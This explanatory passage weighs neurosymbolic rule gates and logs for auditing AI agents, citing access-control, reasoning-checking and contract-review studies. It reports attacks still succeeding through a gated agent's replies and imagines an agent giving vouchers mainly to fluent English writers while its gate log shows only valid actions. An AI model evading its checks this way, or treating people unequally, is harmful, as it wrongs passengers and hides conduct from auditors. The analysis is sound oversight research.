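A survey of 150 papers argues that neural networks alone provide these three abilities poorly, and that adding symbolic rules can provide all three. The papers were selected because they address at least one of the abilities, so the survey is better evidence of what designers are trying to build than of how many errors auditors catch.

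A refund gate is easy to correct. If the airline changes its limit from five hours to three, someone edits one number and the new limit applies to the next request. The gate also verifies every action that passes through it, provided the rules and facts are right.

Explicit rules can make an auditor's work easier too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies policies that control who may use which computer resources. Language models explained these policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The researchers built a tool that computes exactly which requests a policy allows, then has a language model simplify the description. If the simplified version is not accurate enough, the tool shows the exact one. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy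 change.

The case is weakest on traceability. Guo and colleagues require an explanation to reflect "the actual computation performed by the model". A gate's log meets this standard for the gate, but not for the language model behind it. Sankar and colleagues say that their guarantee covers which actions can run, not the model's reasoning.

Suppose an airline lets its agent offer vouchers of up to €50 to passengers on delayed flights, and the agent gives them mainly to people who write in fluent English. Every entry in the log shows a real delay and a permitted amount. The rule explains why the gate allowed each voucher, but not why the agent chose one passenger over another. An auditor could discover the pattern only by comparing passengers, including those who got nothing and so may not appear in the gate's log.

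Supporters can reply that financial auditors check human employees' transactions against rules without knowing the employees' motives. For many purposes, this is enough. A bank can show that it made no loan above a legal limit without knowing why its model proposed each loan. But such checks are not enough to predict what the model will do where no rule applies. The gate also does not control the model's written replies. When Sankar and colleagues tested attacks that did their harm through those replies, 30% still succeeded in customer service and travel tasks with the gate on, compared with 41% without it.

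*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and checks whether it follows, since a model can reach a correct answer through a flawed argument. This can expose a bad argument, but even a valid one may not be how the model reached its answer.

The log is more informative when the rules make the decision instead of checking it afterwards. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses this design to review confidentiality agreements. Language models answer narrow questions about the contract, and a symbolic program applies the company's rules to those answers to decide whether the contract complies. Given the answers, the recorded rule is the actual reason for the verdict. The log doesn't explain why a model answered "yes" to a question about a particular clause, but an auditor can read the clause and check the answer.
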